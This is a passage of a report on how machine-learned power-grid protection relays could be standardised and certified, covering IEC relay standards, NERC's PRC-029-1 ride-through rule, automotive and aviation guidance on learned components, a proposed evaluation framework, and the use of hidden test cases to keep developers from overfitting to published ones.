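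The manufacturer of a learned relay could run the same tests, but the resulting factor would apply only to that version of the model, since retraining might change it. Using a single factor also assumes that a relay that works with one transformer will work with any larger one. That assumption is plausible for a fixed formula, but a network trained on clean and heavily saturated signals might fail on mildly saturated ones.

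### Do the relay standards cover learned models?

The differential standard covers only functions "whose operating characteristic can be defined on a bias-differential plane". The engineer plots differential current against restraint current on this plane and draws a line that separates tripping from not tripping. Software that uses a neural network to repair the current and then applies the usual slope still has such a line, so the standard could cover it. A network that turns raw samples directly into a trip command has no such line and appears to be outside the scope.

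Compliance is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. IEC describes its publications as recommendations and leaves certification to independent bodies. Oelhaf and colleagues write that, in practice, protective relays are trusted only after standardised tests and certification, and that learned methods have no established equivalent.

### From the solar shutdowns to a binding rule

Early disturbances, including the shutdowns of Californian solar plants in 2016 and 2017, led to a binding rule in North America. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the reliability standards that NERC writes for the US grid. In October 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write new standards for plants with inverters, citing 12 NERC reports and noting that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016.

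The order led to the standard PRC-029-1. After a draft failed its third ballot, NERC held a technical conference under a special procedure and submitted the standard in November 2024. FERC approved it the following July in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025).

The earlier standard regulated the settings at which a generator's protection may trip, but the final draft of NERC's *PRC-029-1* (2024) regulates what the plant does. Owners must ensure that "the design and operation" of each plant meet the ride-through requirements, which means that the plant stays connected and continues to operate. The standard also restricts the pauses in output that many inverters made at low voltage.

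The requirement sets out in tables how long a plant must ride through each level of voltage, and the plant must withstand up to four voltage deviations within ten seconds. The limits resemble those in IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary industry standard whose terminology NERC adopted. NERC considered stricter limits but dropped them after the industry objected.

PRC-029-1 applies whatever the type of control algorithm, so it covers learned controllers. It makes measurement errors the owner's responsibility. If an inverter misreads a phase jump as a low frequency and trips while the grid's true voltage and frequency are within the ride-through limits, the plant has failed to ride through, unless one of the standard's exceptions applies. One exception depends on the voltage at the grid side of the plant's main transformer, so a spike only at the inverters would not qualify.

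FERC's approval took effect on 28 August 2025. NERC can enforce approved standards under FERC's oversight, and a separate implementation plan sets when owners must comply. Plants already in service by the standard's effective date can be exempt from the parts that their hardware cannot meet. The exemption lasts until the owner replaces the hardware. FERC gave NERC until 28 August 2026 to clarify what evidence an owner needs for an exemption, and to decide whether to make allowances for projects already under development and for some plants connected through high-voltage direct-current lines.

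### Showing that a plant complies

The phrase "design and operation" covers both what an owner can show before a disturbance and what happens during one. Simulations and laboratory tests can support the design, but the most direct evidence of operation is a recording of a real disturbance. NERC assigns the requirement to "Operations Assessment", which suggests that engineers will judge compliance mainly by reviewing events afterwards.

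Other standards should improve both kinds of evidence. PRC-028-1 requires owners to install equipment that records disturbances, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Updates Rules to Keep Solar and Wind from Grid Glitches* (2025). A draft plan described in NERC's *Consideration of Directives from FERC Order 901* (2024) gave existing plants until 1 January 2030 to comply fully, so some plants may lack good recordings for years. FERC approved new standards for computer models of these plants in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves Solar-Wind Modeling Rules to Prevent Blackouts* (2026).

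Even with good field recordings, engineers learn of a defect only after the plant has tripped. A plant's good record would also be weak evidence about a learned controller if the manufacturer had retrained it since.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 21448 (2022) is the main guidance on sensor limitations in cars. It covers hazards that can arise even when no part is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for learned components. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe.

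The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper introduces learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for consultation.

| Guidance | Binding by itself? | Evidence on degraded inputs | Numerical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
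| ISO 21448 | No | Tests in conditions known to expose the sensors' limits, and a search for unknown ones | The developer sets and justifies it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Evidence that the data and tests cover the inputs the learned component will meet | The developer sets and justifies it |
| UL 4600 | No | An argument, with evidence, that the vehicle copes with sensor faults and limitations | No pass mark |
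| EASA concept paper | No | Checks that the model is stable across its operating conditions and robust in adverse ones | The applicant proposes it |

The bigger difference is who checks the evidence. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince the authority to certify it. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate defects later, as NHTSA did with Tesla's warnings in poor visibility.

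Letting developers set the criterion is reasonable because the systems differ so much. An error that is tolerable in a parking aid could be fatal on a motorway. However, a developer could then choose a mild level of distortion that they already know the system will pass, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well they justify that level.

### A proposed framework for learned grid protection

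Oelhaf and colleagues, who tested two models on distorted inputs, propose in the same study a framework of seven dimensions that every evaluation of learned grid protection should specify. They also rated how fully existing guidance covers each dimension. In the table below, "full" means that the guidance sets an explicit requirement and a procedure for meeting it, and "partial" means that it acknowledges the issue without giving a complete procedure.

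| Dimension | Relay-testing standards | Machine-learning guidance | General AI risk guidance | Reviews of protection research | Dataset documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection objective | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Grid, faults and data source | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Available measurements | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Timing and decision windows | Full | Partial | None | Partial | None |
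| Correct answers and valid samples | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Training and validation | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Results and diagnostics | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |

Relay-testing standards and machine-learning guidance together cover all seven dimensions. The main problem is that nobody has combined them. The relay standards prescribe the timing of a fault, but they have no rule to prevent related samples from appearing in both the training and test data, because a conventional relay has no training data.

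The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and describe them as illustrative. They based the general AI column on a single source on risk management. Elsewhere, they mention aviation guidance and safety-case standards for autonomous products but do not rate them, although these are probably the closest existing models for learned protection.

The framework is a research proposal, and Oelhaf and colleagues say that it is not a certification procedure. It also requires little testing on distorted inputs. Its list of minimum results includes robustness analyses, but the detailed description requires only that researchers who test robustness state which factors they varied. The framework sets no level of distortion and no pass mark. A study could therefore follow it closely and still report a model that fails whenever a sensor saturates, although readers would know which measurements the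 researchers had assumed to be perfect.

### Should a standard prescribe the test waveforms?

The main argument for prescribed waveforms is that they make results comparable. Because Mahendra and Popov gave both relays the same inputs, they could show that one was faster for nearby faults (24.4 ms against 31.1 ms) and the other was faster for faults near the end of the zone (36 ms against 41.9 ms). If each manufacturer had chosen its own faults, those choices could easily have caused a difference of 6 or 7 ms.

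The main argument against relying on known lists of test cases is that a developer can fit a model to them, even unintentionally, by keeping whichever version scores best. The risk is much greater for learned models than for conventional relays. A conventional relay has a limited number of adjustable settings, whereas the simple network in the grid experiments had more than 600,000 weights, enough to memorise the answers to 448 cases.

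A standard could keep the published cases for comparison and add hidden ones. It would publish the grid model, the sensor model and the range of each condition, and an independent laboratory would draw new cases from those ranges for each test. The inception angle, for example, could be anywhere from 0° to 360°. If a model passed every published case but would fail 5% of the cases drawn this way, testing it on 59 independent hidden cases would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. As with distortions kept out of training, the laboratory would need to replace any hidden cases it showed to the developer.
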